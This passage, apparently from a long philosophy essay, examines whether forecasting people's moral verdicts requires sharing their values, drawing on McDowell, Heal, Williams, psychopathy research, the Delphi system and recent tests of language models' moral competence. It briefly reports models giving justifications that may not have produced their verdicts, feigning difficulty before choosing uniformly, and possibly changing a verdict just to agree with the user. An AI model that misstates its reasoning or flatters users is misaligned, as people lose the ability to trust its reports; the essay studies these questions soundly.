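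Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument is about learning. A child hears adults call only a finite number of acts cruel, yet she goes on to apply the word to new acts, and other people mostly understand her. If the examples had nothing in common, they would give her no more reason to call the next act cruel than to call it anything else, and her success would be luck. They conclude that the acts share a descriptive pattern, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

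The argument works quite well for the case of the nurse. A child who has heard adults call it kind to praise a bad drawing, or to promise a frightened patient that all will be well, can draw on those examples when she hears about the dying woman. The argument is weaker for the sale of the memory, because it is only as strong as the agreement it is meant to explain. If people who had never considered such a sale gave much the same verdict for similar reasons, they would presumably be following something they had learned, but if they split evenly and their reasons had little in common, there would be less agreement for a learned pattern to explain.

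A follower of McDowell can also reply that learners share more than the examples, because they are all human and tend to see the same things as similar. McDowell makes this point even about arithmetic. A pupil who learns to continue a series of numbers relies on inclinations she acquired in training, and nothing independent of those inclinations fixes how she will go on. A creature with other inclinations could see the same examples of cruelty and judge new cases differently. The pattern would then lie partly in how people respond to acts.

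A pattern in people's responses to acts is just as useful for predicting moral verdicts as a pattern in the acts themselves, if the forecaster has some access to those responses. She may have the responses herself, imagine them, or have seen enough of them in other people.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also object that shapelessness violates the platitude that whether a word applies to a thing depends on what the thing is like. Tsu (2012) tries in part to answer this objection in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. But the dependence could hold separately in each case. Kicking a dog may be cruel because of the pain, and forgetting the invitation may be cruel because of the humiliation, even if pain and humiliation don't belong to one neutral kind.

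Väyrynen doubts that the dispute concerns anything special about values. We also seem unable to list everything "painful" covers without using the word, yet people learn to predict how others use it. Biologists' terms for the structures of organisms may behave the same way, because an organism can develop the same structure after losing a gene that normally helps to produce it. If so, it is common for a word not to be reducible to other words.

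He also separates the acts that a word correctly applies to from the acts that its users apply it to, since users can be wrong. Philosophers who debate shapelessness are discussing the correct applications, while someone forecasting verdicts needs to predict the actual ones. If there is a right answer about the nurse, then either the seventy people who accept her lie or the thirty who reject it are mistaken, and a forecaster has to predict both groups. Even with a simple formula for real kindness, the forecaster would not know how many people get it wrong. People's use of "kind" could also be fairly regular even if kindness itself were shapeless.

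### Thinking about the same subject

Jane Heal, a philosopher at Cambridge, gives a different reason why a forecaster cannot stay entirely outside the thinking it predicts. To predict what a careful person will answer when asked to multiply 17 by 24, you could study her past answers, but the obvious method is to do the multiplication yourself and predict 408. Heal calls this co-cognition, thinking about the same subject matter as the person you are predicting.

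Her argument, applied to verdicts, is roughly that what someone concludes depends on which facts they find relevant. Almost any fact could be relevant to almost any question, so nobody can write out in advance a theory of which facts are relevant to which questions. But we can tell what is relevant, and we use this ability whenever we think about a subject ourselves. To predict where someone's reasoning will lead, we therefore have to use it on the subject they are reasoning about.

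The nurse's case shows why this is plausible. Suppose we learn that the dying woman spent ten years trying to find out how her husband had died, after officials had lied to her about it. Many people would then think worse of the lie about her son. A forecaster's list of features, such as "the patient is dying" and "the lie comforts her", would have no entry for the husband. To see that he matters, the forecaster has to think about what being lied to has meant in this woman's life. In the case of the memory, no list of features exists yet, so the forecaster has to think about what the widower loses and whether his wife had any claim on it.

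Heal intends her thesis to be a priori, knowable by reflection without experiments. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who discuss and amend it in *Rethinking Co-Cognition*, note that she limits it to cases where we already know some of a person's thoughts and want to predict others. Many useful forecasts fall outside that limit. A survey firm that knows how hospice nurses have answered similar questions can forecast their answers without following anyone's reasoning. The 22-weight regression for driverless cars did the same, in a limited setting where people had listed the relevant features beforehand. Co-cognition also works badly for verdicts that don't come from reasoning, such as sudden disgust at the clinic's machinery.

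Even where the thesis applies, it does not require shared values, because a person can reason from a premise she rejects. An atheist can suppose that God forbids all lying, work out what follows for the nurse, and correctly predict what a strict believer will say. She has thought about the same subject as the believer without adopting the premise.

It is hard to tell whether a language model co-cognizes. Heal (1994) discusses an account on which a person tacitly knows a theory only if, for each of its propositions, the person contains a separate element that plays a causal role. By analogy, a model that stored thousands of separate generalisations, such as "people who value honesty object to lies at deathbeds", would have a theory of people. A model that used the same internal machinery to work through the woman's situation and to predict others' views of it would be closer to co-cognizing.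 Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to tell which kind it is, and neither finding would establish that the model values honesty.

### The observer who does not share the values

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argues that a perceptive observer can anticipate how a community will use moral concepts unlike her own in new situations, without holding the community's values. She first has to grasp the evaluative point of such a concept in imagination. Williams agrees with McDowell that she can't treat it as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. He compares her with someone who understands a school's slang but may not properly use it because she is not a member.

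Williams accepts most of the argument that predicting moral verdicts requires sharing the values behind them. He denies only that taking up an outlook well enough to predict from it means adopting it. This fits much ordinary experience. Historians explain what counted as dishonour among duellists without sharing their values, and lawyers anticipate the rulings of judges whose politics they dislike.

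A divided public gives another reason to side with him. No forecaster can consistently hold all the values of a population that disagrees. Suppose that 40% of people think that remembering is a duty to the dead, and that 80% of them would call the sale of the memory wrong. The other 60% think of a memory as the owner's to dispose of, and 15% of them would call the sale wrong. The overall share is

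0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.41.

A forecaster who believed in the duty and expected everyone to respond as her own group does would predict 0.80, about twice the true figure. To get it right, she has to imagine the outlook she doesn't hold and know how many people hold each. She can estimate the 0.80 and the 0.15 by imagining each outlook, but she needs evidence about the population to get the 40%.

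There are thus at least three ways to arrive at a forecast:

| Way of forecasting | The nurse's lie | The sale of the memory | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a value | She thinks that the dying deserve the truth and expects others to object as she does | The sale strikes her as disloyal, and she expects it to strike others that way | People with other values |
| Imagining a value | She asks how the lie looks to someone who prizes honesty, and to someone who prizes comfort | She supposes that the living owe remembrance to the dead and works out what follows | Values she cannot make sense of |
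| Tracking a statistical pattern | She finds that most people accepted earlier lies that comforted the dying | She averages past verdicts on love letters, heirlooms and graves | Considerations absent from past cases |

People mix these methods, and a machine could too. A language model's training data includes many accounts of why people value honesty or remembrance, so the model may be able to work out what someone with those values would say about a new case. It could also match surface features of the case to earlier verdicts. Either method would produce forecasts without the model sharing the values, although a good forecast does not rule out that the model shares them.

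### Offenders who may not share the values

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt, seem to care less than others about moral rules. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five kinds of moral concern. Those with stronger psychopathic traits showed less concern about harm and fairness. If predicting moral verdicts required sharing the values behind them, people with these traits should be bad at predicting what others will condemn.

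Early results suggested that psychopathic offenders tend not to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Researchers used the moral/conventional task, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Most children say that talking in class would then be acceptable but hitting would not. *Psychopaths and blame* recounts a small study by James Blair in which psychopathic offenders tended to deny that any of the acts would become acceptable.

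The men may have given this answer because they could not tell the two kinds of rule apart. Or they may have known the difference and condemned everything to look good, which would be an understandable strategy for someone in an institution. In his version, Blair also asked the men for their own opinions, so the results could not separate what they endorsed from what they knew about other people's standards.

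Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the task to deal with both problems. They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort acts into those that society regards as wrong whatever the rules say and those that are wrong only because of a rule. They scored the answers for accuracy, so a prisoner who called every act a moral wrong would lose points. Total psychopathy scores did not predict accuracy, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ.

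Of the human studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people can predict moral verdicts, because the right answer depended on society's view. It counts against the claim that people need normal moral concern to know which acts others condemn. It is not decisive, since a study of 109 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27 and could easily miss a weaker one. Psychopathy also weakens moral concern but may not remove it, and all these men had heard other people praise and blame since childhood.

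*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a later comparison in which online workers in the United States judged a set of moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only personal standards, they should make no difference to estimates of society's view. The results suggested that both personal standards and the understanding of social norms play a part. However, an unusual estimate of society's view is not necessarily less accurate, and checking its accuracy requires comparing it with society's actual verdicts.

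The best-known study in this field, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions in the Netherlands. The men read 21 dilemmas in which harming one person would bring some benefit, usually to others. In seven the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to redirect a train, and in 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a bridge. After each dilemma, the men answered yes or no to "Would you X?", where X was the harmful act, rather than predicting other people's verdicts.

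All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harm than to personal harm, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing. During a stressful test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it.

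The Dutch study had only 14 psychopathic offenders, too few to give good evidence that the groups were the same. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) later combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. The first correlation corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. A comparison as small as the Dutch one would have had less than one chance in five of detecting a gap that size. The psychopathic offenders did say yes more often in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where personal harm would help others, and in four of these the difference was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

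The wording of the questions is also a problem, because people who say what they would do are neither judging the act nor predicting anyone's verdict. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that these traits affect what people say they would choose but not how they judge the act. Cima and colleagues asked about choice and found no difference. The two results are hard to reconcile, unless the Dutch study was too small to detect one.

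Other experiments found differences in judgment when they asked about different acts. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that the psychopathic group judged accidental harms more permissible. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgments about causing emotional distress. Its explanation is that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles and do not isolate people's reactions to a victim's distress.

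These differences were in people's own verdicts, so they don't show that anyone would be bad at predicting other people's. A man who sees little wrong with frightening someone may still know that most people object. But if the explanation in terms of abstract principles is right, a forecaster without the usual reactions might go wrong in cases where people feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. The sale of the memory could be such a case.

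None of this research tests unfamiliar cases properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, researchers disagree about whether the moral/conventional task identifies moral judgments. They have relied heavily on schoolyard offences, such as hitting another child, and have hardly ever used serious offences from other cultures, such as blasphemy or marrying a cousin. People who grew up with schoolyard rules could have memorised the right answers about hitting.

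### Forecasting verdicts on new kinds of case

Forecasters can succeed on familiar cases while following different rules. One rule might allow a lie if it spares someone pain and she could do nothing with the truth. Another might allow a lie if the person who hears it would have agreed to it beforehand. Both rules usually give the same answer about praising a child's drawing or comforting a confused patient. They give different answers about the nurse if the dying woman had always insisted on the truth. Neither rule applies to the sale of the memory, because nobody lied.

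Familiar cases also provide little evidence about shapelessness. For any finite set of acts, some neutral description covers exactly the ones people called cruel, even if that description is just a long list joined by "or". A system that reproduces past verdicts might have found a real pattern or something much closer to a list.

A test on cases held back from training is better, but it may test only new combinations of old considerations. A weighted formula like the one for driverless cars can handle a new combination as long as the features have all appeared in earlier cases. If we add a feature z, "gives up a memory of the dead", with weight u, the formula gains a term uz. Since z was zero in every earlier case, uz was zero too, whatever the value of u. Past verdicts therefore fit every value of u equally well. To estimate u, a forecaster needs some connection between z and things that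 people have already judged, such as loyalty or property.

Most of the evidence on language models concerns new combinations of familiar features. Older models made errors on reworded sentences, but several did well on newly written acts. Memory alone does not explain that success, but the new acts varied features such as harm, intention and vulnerability, which people have judged many times before.

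A test that bears on shapelessness would need cases like the sale of the memory, where the closest precedents support different verdicts. Researchers would describe each case in neutral language and record the system's forecasts before asking anyone for a verdict. They would then survey two separate random samples. The difference between the two results would give a rough lower limit on the error to expect from even a very good forecaster. Researchers should also compare the system with a simple method that copies the verdict from the most similar earlier case. If the system did no better than that method, the test would provide no evidence that it had grasped the new consideration.

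A current language model could pass this test without refuting shapelessness. McDowell's outsider tries to predict the use of "cruel" from a neutral description of the world, whereas a language model has read millions of sentences in which people call acts cruel, petty or loyal and explain why. The model is like someone who has spent years reading in the community's libraries, and McDowell can agree that such a reader might learn to apply these words to new cases as insiders do.

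Only a system that has never been trained on evaluative words would be in the outsider's position. Researchers could train one on neutral descriptions of acts, labelled only by whether people applied a certain word to them, and then test it on new kinds of act. They could train a second system on the same acts with evaluative descriptions added, such as "he humiliated her". If the second system did far better on the new kinds, the evaluative words would carry information that the first system could not recover from the neutral descriptions, as we would expect if the concept were shapeless.

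Success by the neutral system would be more informative than failure. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so we can't infer it from a pattern being too complex for us to capture. A system could also fail for lack of data even if a pattern existed. Suppose, for illustration, that the system would succeed 40% of the time if there were a learnable neutral pattern and 5% of the time if there were none. A success would multiply the odds in favour of a pattern by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. A failure would multiply the odds against it by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6.

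Even repeated success would show a neutral pattern only in what people call cruel, not in what is actually cruel, because the survey measures how people use the word, including when they use it mistakenly. Nor would it show whether the system shared anyone's values, since Williams's observer and a sincere member of the community could both predict that 41% of the public will condemn the widower.

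## When does a model's output count as its own moral judgment?

Suppose the dying woman had made her nurse promise, weeks earlier, never to lie to her. Many more people would then object to the lie about her son. Someone describes this version to a language model, which replies, "80% of people would call this wrong" and "This is wrong." The first sentence is a verdict forecast, and we can check it with a survey. The second has the form of a moral judgment, but a student could write it in an exam without believing it. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed for such a sentence to express someone's own judgment, and their accounts differ on whether a machine can make one.

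### Beliefs, attitudes, motives and reasons

On the simplest account, judging that the lie was wrong means believing that it was wrong, much as one believes that it rained. This doesn't require feelings, so any system that has beliefs could make moral judgments. The forecast expresses a different belief, about what people think of the lie. Someone who believes the lie was wrong will normally still believe it after a new survey finds that only 20% object. She will also draw other conclusions from it, such as that the nurse owes the family an apology. The two beliefs would be the same only if an act's wrongness consisted in most people disapproving of it, which is a contested theory of ethics.

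Other philosophers deny that "This is wrong" states a belief. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that someone who tells a thief he acted wrongly in stealing states no fact beyond the theft itself, but expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. On this view, a system with no attitudes would make no moral judgment, whatever it printed. Allan Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats moral judgment as closer to planning than to feeling. To think that the nurse ought to have told the truth is, roughly, to plan to tell the truth if one were in her place. A model will never be in her place, but it could have stable policies for such situations that control what it does.

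A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes a result that separates these two versions. Models labelled tragic trade-offs difficult, then resolved them almost uniformly, whereas people who are truly undecided choose roughly at random. The researchers call this "shedding crocodile tears" and suspect a hidden ranking of values. The label is poor evidence of a feeling, but a settled plan would produce uniform choices.

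On one of the other two accounts, a moral judgment must tend to motivate the person who makes it, so someone who calls lying to patients wrong but feels no reluctance to do it hasn't really judged it wrong. On the other, the judgment must arise from considerations that bear on the act, such as the promise and the little time the woman had left. A forecast need not meet either condition, because someone can be certain from a survey alone that 80% of people object to an act and feel no reluctance to do it.

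### Moral words in inverted commas

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a strong version of the motivational account. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he wrote that someone who says "I ought to keep my promise" may be reporting that the people around her require it, reporting that she feels obliged, or making a value judgment. Hare thought that she makes a value judgment only if she accepts that she must also assent to the command "Let me keep my promise." If she uses "ought" just to allude to other people's value judgments, she uses it in what Hare called inverted commas. For example, a lodger who says that one ought to be in by ten, and means only that the landlady thinks so, is not making a value judgment.

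A model's "This is wrong" could also be an inverted-commas use. It would then be a shortened forecast of people's moral judgments that leaves out the percentage and the population.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that using moral words accurately does not settle whether someone makes moral judgments. He imagines a person, blind from birth, who names colours as reliably as anyone because a device lets her feel through her skin which surfaces have the properties that make things look red or green. Some philosophers would deny that she has mastered colour words, because they think mastery requires being able to have the visual experiences. Others would disagree, but her accuracy can't settle the dispute, since both sides accept it. Smith makes the same point about the amoralist, an imagined person who sorts right from wrong as well as others do but doesn't care, and who may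 be trying to make moral judgments and failing.

A model that forecasts people's moral verdicts has a weaker claim to making its own judgments than the blind woman who names colours with a device. Her device responds to surfaces, so she would still name a coat's true colour if yellow lighting made everyone else in the room misjudge it. The model predicts what people will conclude, so when they are mistaken, it has to repeat their mistake to be accurate.

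Smith was answering David Brink, who had defended the amoralist in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Brink thinks we can imagine someone who believes a moral demand is genuine, not just that other people recognise it, and is still indifferent to it. For example, a man might conclude, against nearly everyone he knows, that eating meat is wrong, and eat it anyway. He can't be using "wrong" to report what they call wrong, because they don't call eating meat wrong. If Brink is right, a model that never acted on its verdicts might still be making moral judgments. The Dutch psychologists who concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care were describing amoralists of Brink's kind. Smith could reply that the psychopaths knew only what other people call wrong.

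The example of the man with the steak suggests a test. If a model uses "wrong" only to refer to public opinion, we would expect it not to call an act wrong while predicting that most people accept it. If its verdicts regularly differ from its forecasts and it defends them consistently, that would count against this reading. The word might still refer to the opinions of a smaller group, such as the raters whose preferences shaped the model's answers.

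Smith's positive argument is about changes of mind. When an argument convinces a good person that she has been supporting the wrong party, she normally becomes motivated to vote for the other one. Brink has to explain this with a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith finds that desire oddly detached, since good people care directly about things like fairness or their children's welfare. He allows exceptions where the motivation doesn't follow, such as depression and weakness of will, but counts them as failures of rationality.

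One could try something similar with a model by persuading it that a practice is wrong and then giving it a task that involves the practice. In *Beyond Verdicts*, the survey of 69 papers, Snoswell and colleagues report that models' understanding of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour. This gap would give Smith, but not Brink, reason to doubt that such models make moral judgments.

The connection between verdict and conduct can also come from outside the model. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated review, describes a 2021 experiment by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which a model of common-sense morality steered a game-playing agent. The agent's immoral behaviour fell by 39% with no loss in performance. If someone disconnected the steering, the moral model would give the same verdicts, but they would no longer affect the agent's behaviour. On the motivational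 account, the moral model alone makes no moral judgments, and the combined system comes closer to making them even though the verdicts are identical.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, a system trained on crowd workers' moral judgments, gives answers such as "it's wrong" and "it's rude". Its developers say it predicts what people think. Critics replied that a system that gives such answers is doing more than describing people's views.

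In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe building Delphi from UNICORN, a version of an 11-billion-parameter Google model with extra training on common-sense questions. Common sense matters because judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what sockets do. They then trained the model on the Norm Bank, about 1.7 million entries drawn from four earlier collections. Most entries pair a short description of an act with a label (good, bad or a matter of individual discretion) and a phrase such as "it's rude". Others are general statements, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", labelled by whether society agrees. To supply examples of disagreement, the developers used automatic rules to reverse many of these statements.

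On new entries, Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Part of this lead probably comes from learning how these particular annotators label, because Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples. It also responded to details, calling killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. In tests on 259 situations that the developers wrote themselves, an added detail always shifted Delphi's answer in the same direction as people's, though not always by the same amount. Delphi was sometimes wrong about other cultures' norms. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean.

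In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticised the 2021 version of Delphi, which its developers had presented as a model of descriptive ethics. They pointed out that a description of what people think could at best match the spread of answers from a poll of the population behind the data. Delphi instead gives a verdict. They argued that a moral judgment is by its nature a prescription about how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgments is normative whatever its makers intend. They also responded to the developers' mention of a "moral textbook" for teaching machines, writing that "Descriptive models do not require textbooks, and do not make decisions."

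The critics base another argument on disagreement among the annotators. A good description of a divided population includes conflicting verdicts, but a system of ethics that included them would contradict itself. The variety of opinion in the Norm Bank, which the developers had presented as an advantage, is therefore an advantage only if Delphi is describing people's moral views. The critics also object that the labels mix different kinds of norm. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is advice about health and the second is a religious rule.

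In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the judgments of participants in the United States and is not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions. They also say they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank. They argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would. They draw on John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgments, and Jiang and colleagues agree that a moral system needs both people's judgments and principles to correct them.

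Delphi is harder to defend as a pure forecaster because its developers were willing to correct the crowd's judgments. They gave it 8,094 statements that attribute human rights to particular groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. But if Delphi is a forecaster, a disagreement is an error only if the annotators would have affirmed the right. Some of the disagreements may also have described an unjust world, since the rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" the right.

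The developers also built a hybrid that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It did 3.7% better on morally charged questions from the public demonstration but 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank, so it was slightly worse at predicting the annotators' ordinary verdicts. These changes make sense for a system that people might consult, but they aim to improve its verdicts as well as its predictions.

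The critics' argument also has a difficulty. Talat and colleagues deny that Delphi has agency, so if "it's wrong" is a prescription, somebody else must be issuing it. But the annotators never saw the new case, and the developers disclaim the answer. The critics see this as a danger in itself, because nobody is clearly accountable for a verdict that a user may act on. That is a strong objection to how Delphi presents its output, but it doesn't show that Delphi makes moral judgments. On Hare's account, Delphi's "wrong" is most naturally an inverted-commas use, meaning "what others call wrong", because Delphi was trained only to match other people's labels. An answer like "about 80% of our annotators would call this wrong" would have made that clear and preserved the disagreement that a single verdict hides.

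### The facsimile problem

Delphi gives almost no reasons for its verdicts, while current models give many, though those reasons may have nothing to do with the verdict.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to telling these apart is what the team calls the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without reasoning in that way. A model asked about the nurse might mention honesty and mercy simply because essays on deathbed lies usually do. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one member of the team works, the team thinks proof of competence would probably be the best evidence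 that a model will perform reliably at scale in uses such as deciding how to allocate organs for transplant.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) defines moral competence as identifying and understanding moral reasons, responding to them, and constraining one's behaviour accordingly. This definition combines the motivational and reasons-based accounts.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) use arithmetic to explain the gap between prediction and competence. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger. Suppose 60% of a class answer 16 to 8 × 0.5, and the rest answer 4. A perfect forecaster of the class's answers would give 16 a probability of 0.60, while someone who can multiply would answer 4.

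The example shows that forecasting answers is different from being good at arithmetic. The forecaster may still be good at arithmetic, because foreseeing the 16 may take the co-cognition that Heal describes. The comparison is also harder to apply to the nurse than to sums, because everyone can check that the correct answer is 4. When most people judge an act correctly, an excellent forecaster and an excellent judge will give the same verdict, and there is no agreed way to identify the cases where most people are wrong.

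### Do models respond to moral reasons?

Few tests of language models try to find out whether a model's output is its own moral judgment. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 68 of the 69 papers tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as crowd workers' answers. Although 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, none investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

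Kilov and colleagues tried to measure the steps that lead to a verdict. They asked six models and a group of people to identify what mattered morally in a scenario, weigh it, say why it mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. A separate group of 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, considering more than the verdict. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from earlier research. The second used 12 new ones that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. It also added answers from professional philosophers, and a new group of 586 people did the assessing.

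The results come as log-odds, β, which one can convert into the chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the human one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying what mattered, so assessors would prefer its answer to a human's about 58% of the time. Four of the six models beat the human answers on this step, and no model did significantly worse than people on any step. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35 on the same step, so assessors would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people, while the other three models did about as well.

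Older tests seem to have made the task easier for models by including only the facts worth considering. In the nurse's case, a typical test would mention the promise and the lie but not the colour of the curtains. The two experiments are hard to compare directly, however, because most assessors in the first lived in the United States and Canada, and most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each scenario, which set a higher standard for the models than the average person's answer would have. The professional philosophers did no better than the other people, which may mean that they have no special skill here or that lay assessors don't reward it. A model can also win assessors' approval with a good imitation of moral judgment.

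In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' verdicts and the reasons they gave for them. They selected 500 cases from a well-known ethics benchmark and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of verdicts. For everyday wrongs, and for some of the cases about duties and excuses, people and models also chose from a list of ten moral principles those that explained their verdict.

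To compare two sets of principles, the researchers divided the number that both sets contain by the number that appear in either. If a person objects to the nurse's lie as dishonest and as a broken promise, and a model objects to it as dishonest and disrespectful, they share one principle out of three, and the overlap is 0.33. The averages were:

| Type of case | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
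|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The last column includes four smaller open models. People agree little with one another, and models agree with people only slightly less. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models have an alien morality. A consistent difference in how models and people treat excuses is stronger evidence. In one case, a driver explains that he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57.0% of cases. The models also appealed much less often than people to the duty to keep promises, which matters for the nurse.

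If a model's verdicts rest on different reasons from people's, it is a less reliable stand-in for them in new cases where those reasons lead to different verdicts. The difference in reasons does not count against the view that the model judges, because two people who condemn the same lie for different reasons have both judged it. A system that merely copied human opinion should also copy people's reasons. Machidon and colleagues caution that the reason a model states may not be what caused its verdict.

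Other experiments suggest that the connection was often weak in older models. In a 2024 experiment by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, described in MINT Lab's review, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed general moral values and judged concrete cases. The values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the verdicts, compared with 17% to 38% among people. In a 2025 study by Keenan Samway and colleagues, models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, but more to consequences when they explained their choices afterwards. We would doubt a nurse who told the truth because she had promised to but later defended it only by its good results.

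The Cosmos Institute blog post *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* defends the opposite view. It holds that frontier models now answer almost any moral question more sensibly and with more sophistication than most people would. It also treats their success in deciding which requests to refuse, across an enormous number of conversations, as evidence of normative reasoning. A good facsimile of moral reasoning would also give sophisticated answers, so the first point is weak evidence. The refusals are better evidence because they show that a model's verdicts affect its conduct, but they don't show that the right considerations produced those verdicts.

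### Asking one model for both answers

The most direct way to separate a verdict from a forecast is to ask one model for both. The experiment on reporting crimes came close, but its forecasts were about conduct rather than moral judgments. Dillion and colleagues obtained both from the same models on moral scenarios. The verdicts and forecasts must have differed, since the forecasts generally matched people's answers more closely.

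For survey questions in general, the results from Meister and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the gap. GPT-4's written estimates were 0.229 from the human distribution on average, and its direct answers were 0.550 from it. The distance between two distributions can't be greater than the distance by way of a third. If d is the average distance between GPT-4's answers and its estimates on the same questions, then

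0.550 ≤ d + 0.229, so d ≥ 0.321.

At least 32% of the probability in GPT-4's answers would have to move to other options for them to match its own estimates of what people say. GPT-4 is old, and the questions were not specifically moral, so the figure may be quite different for a current model's verdict on the nurse.

A gap like this shows that a model can treat the two questions differently, but both answers could still be habits of output. A better experiment would give the model new information and record which answer moves:

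| New information | The forecast should... | The verdict should... |
|---|---|---|
| A new survey finds that only 20% object | fall to about 20% | change little |
| The people surveyed don't know about the promise | fall to the share who object to the lie alone | stay the same |
| The woman had released the nurse from the promise | fall as far as people care about the promise | soften, if the promise was the model's reason |

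The most useful case is the one in which the model knows about the promise but the respondents don't. Someone judging the act would take the promise into account, while someone forecasting the respondents' answers would have to set it aside. If the model's verdict softens along with its forecast, "wrong" probably refers to what those people would say. If its forecast stays at 80%, it is probably attributing its own verdict to them. The new survey is harder to interpret, because a chatbot may change its verdict just to agree with the user.

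### Why a chatbot is a poor example of a forecaster

All four accounts allow a system to predict moral judgments without making any. The attitude and motivational accounts allow this most easily, since a system with no attitudes and no conduct to guide could still predict accurately. The belief account also allows it, unless wrongness is the same thing as majority disapproval. In that case, an accurate forecaster with beliefs would be making moral judgments.

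The account based on reasons makes predicting moral judgments hardest to separate from making them. In an unfamiliar case, a good forecaster has to respond to much the same facts as a good judge, including the nurse's promise. But the promise changes the forecast only because the people whose judgments are being forecast care about promises. If they stopped caring, an accurate forecaster would stop counting the promise, while a judge who thinks the promise itself made the lie wrong would still count it.

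The 22-weight regression for driverless cars is a clear example of such a forecaster, because its weights would change to fit whatever the visitors chose. Chatbots are not clear examples, because their developers use raters' preferences to train them to advise people. A chatbot's "This is wrong" is therefore advice to the user rather than a prediction about a stated population. The verdict can also affect what the system does, as when a chatbot refuses to help with something it has labeled wrong. Ayer might dismiss such a refusal as a mechanism that involves no disapproval, but on Gibbard's account it could be a sign of a settled plan.

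This makes chatbots poor evidence about whether forecasting requires judgment. When a chatbot correctly predicts that 80% of people will condemn the nurse, it may be drawing on whatever it uses to advise a nurse who asks what she should do. A fairer test would use a system trained to predict what people say but never trained to give advice.

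## Can an AI be designed to report moral opinions without adopting them?

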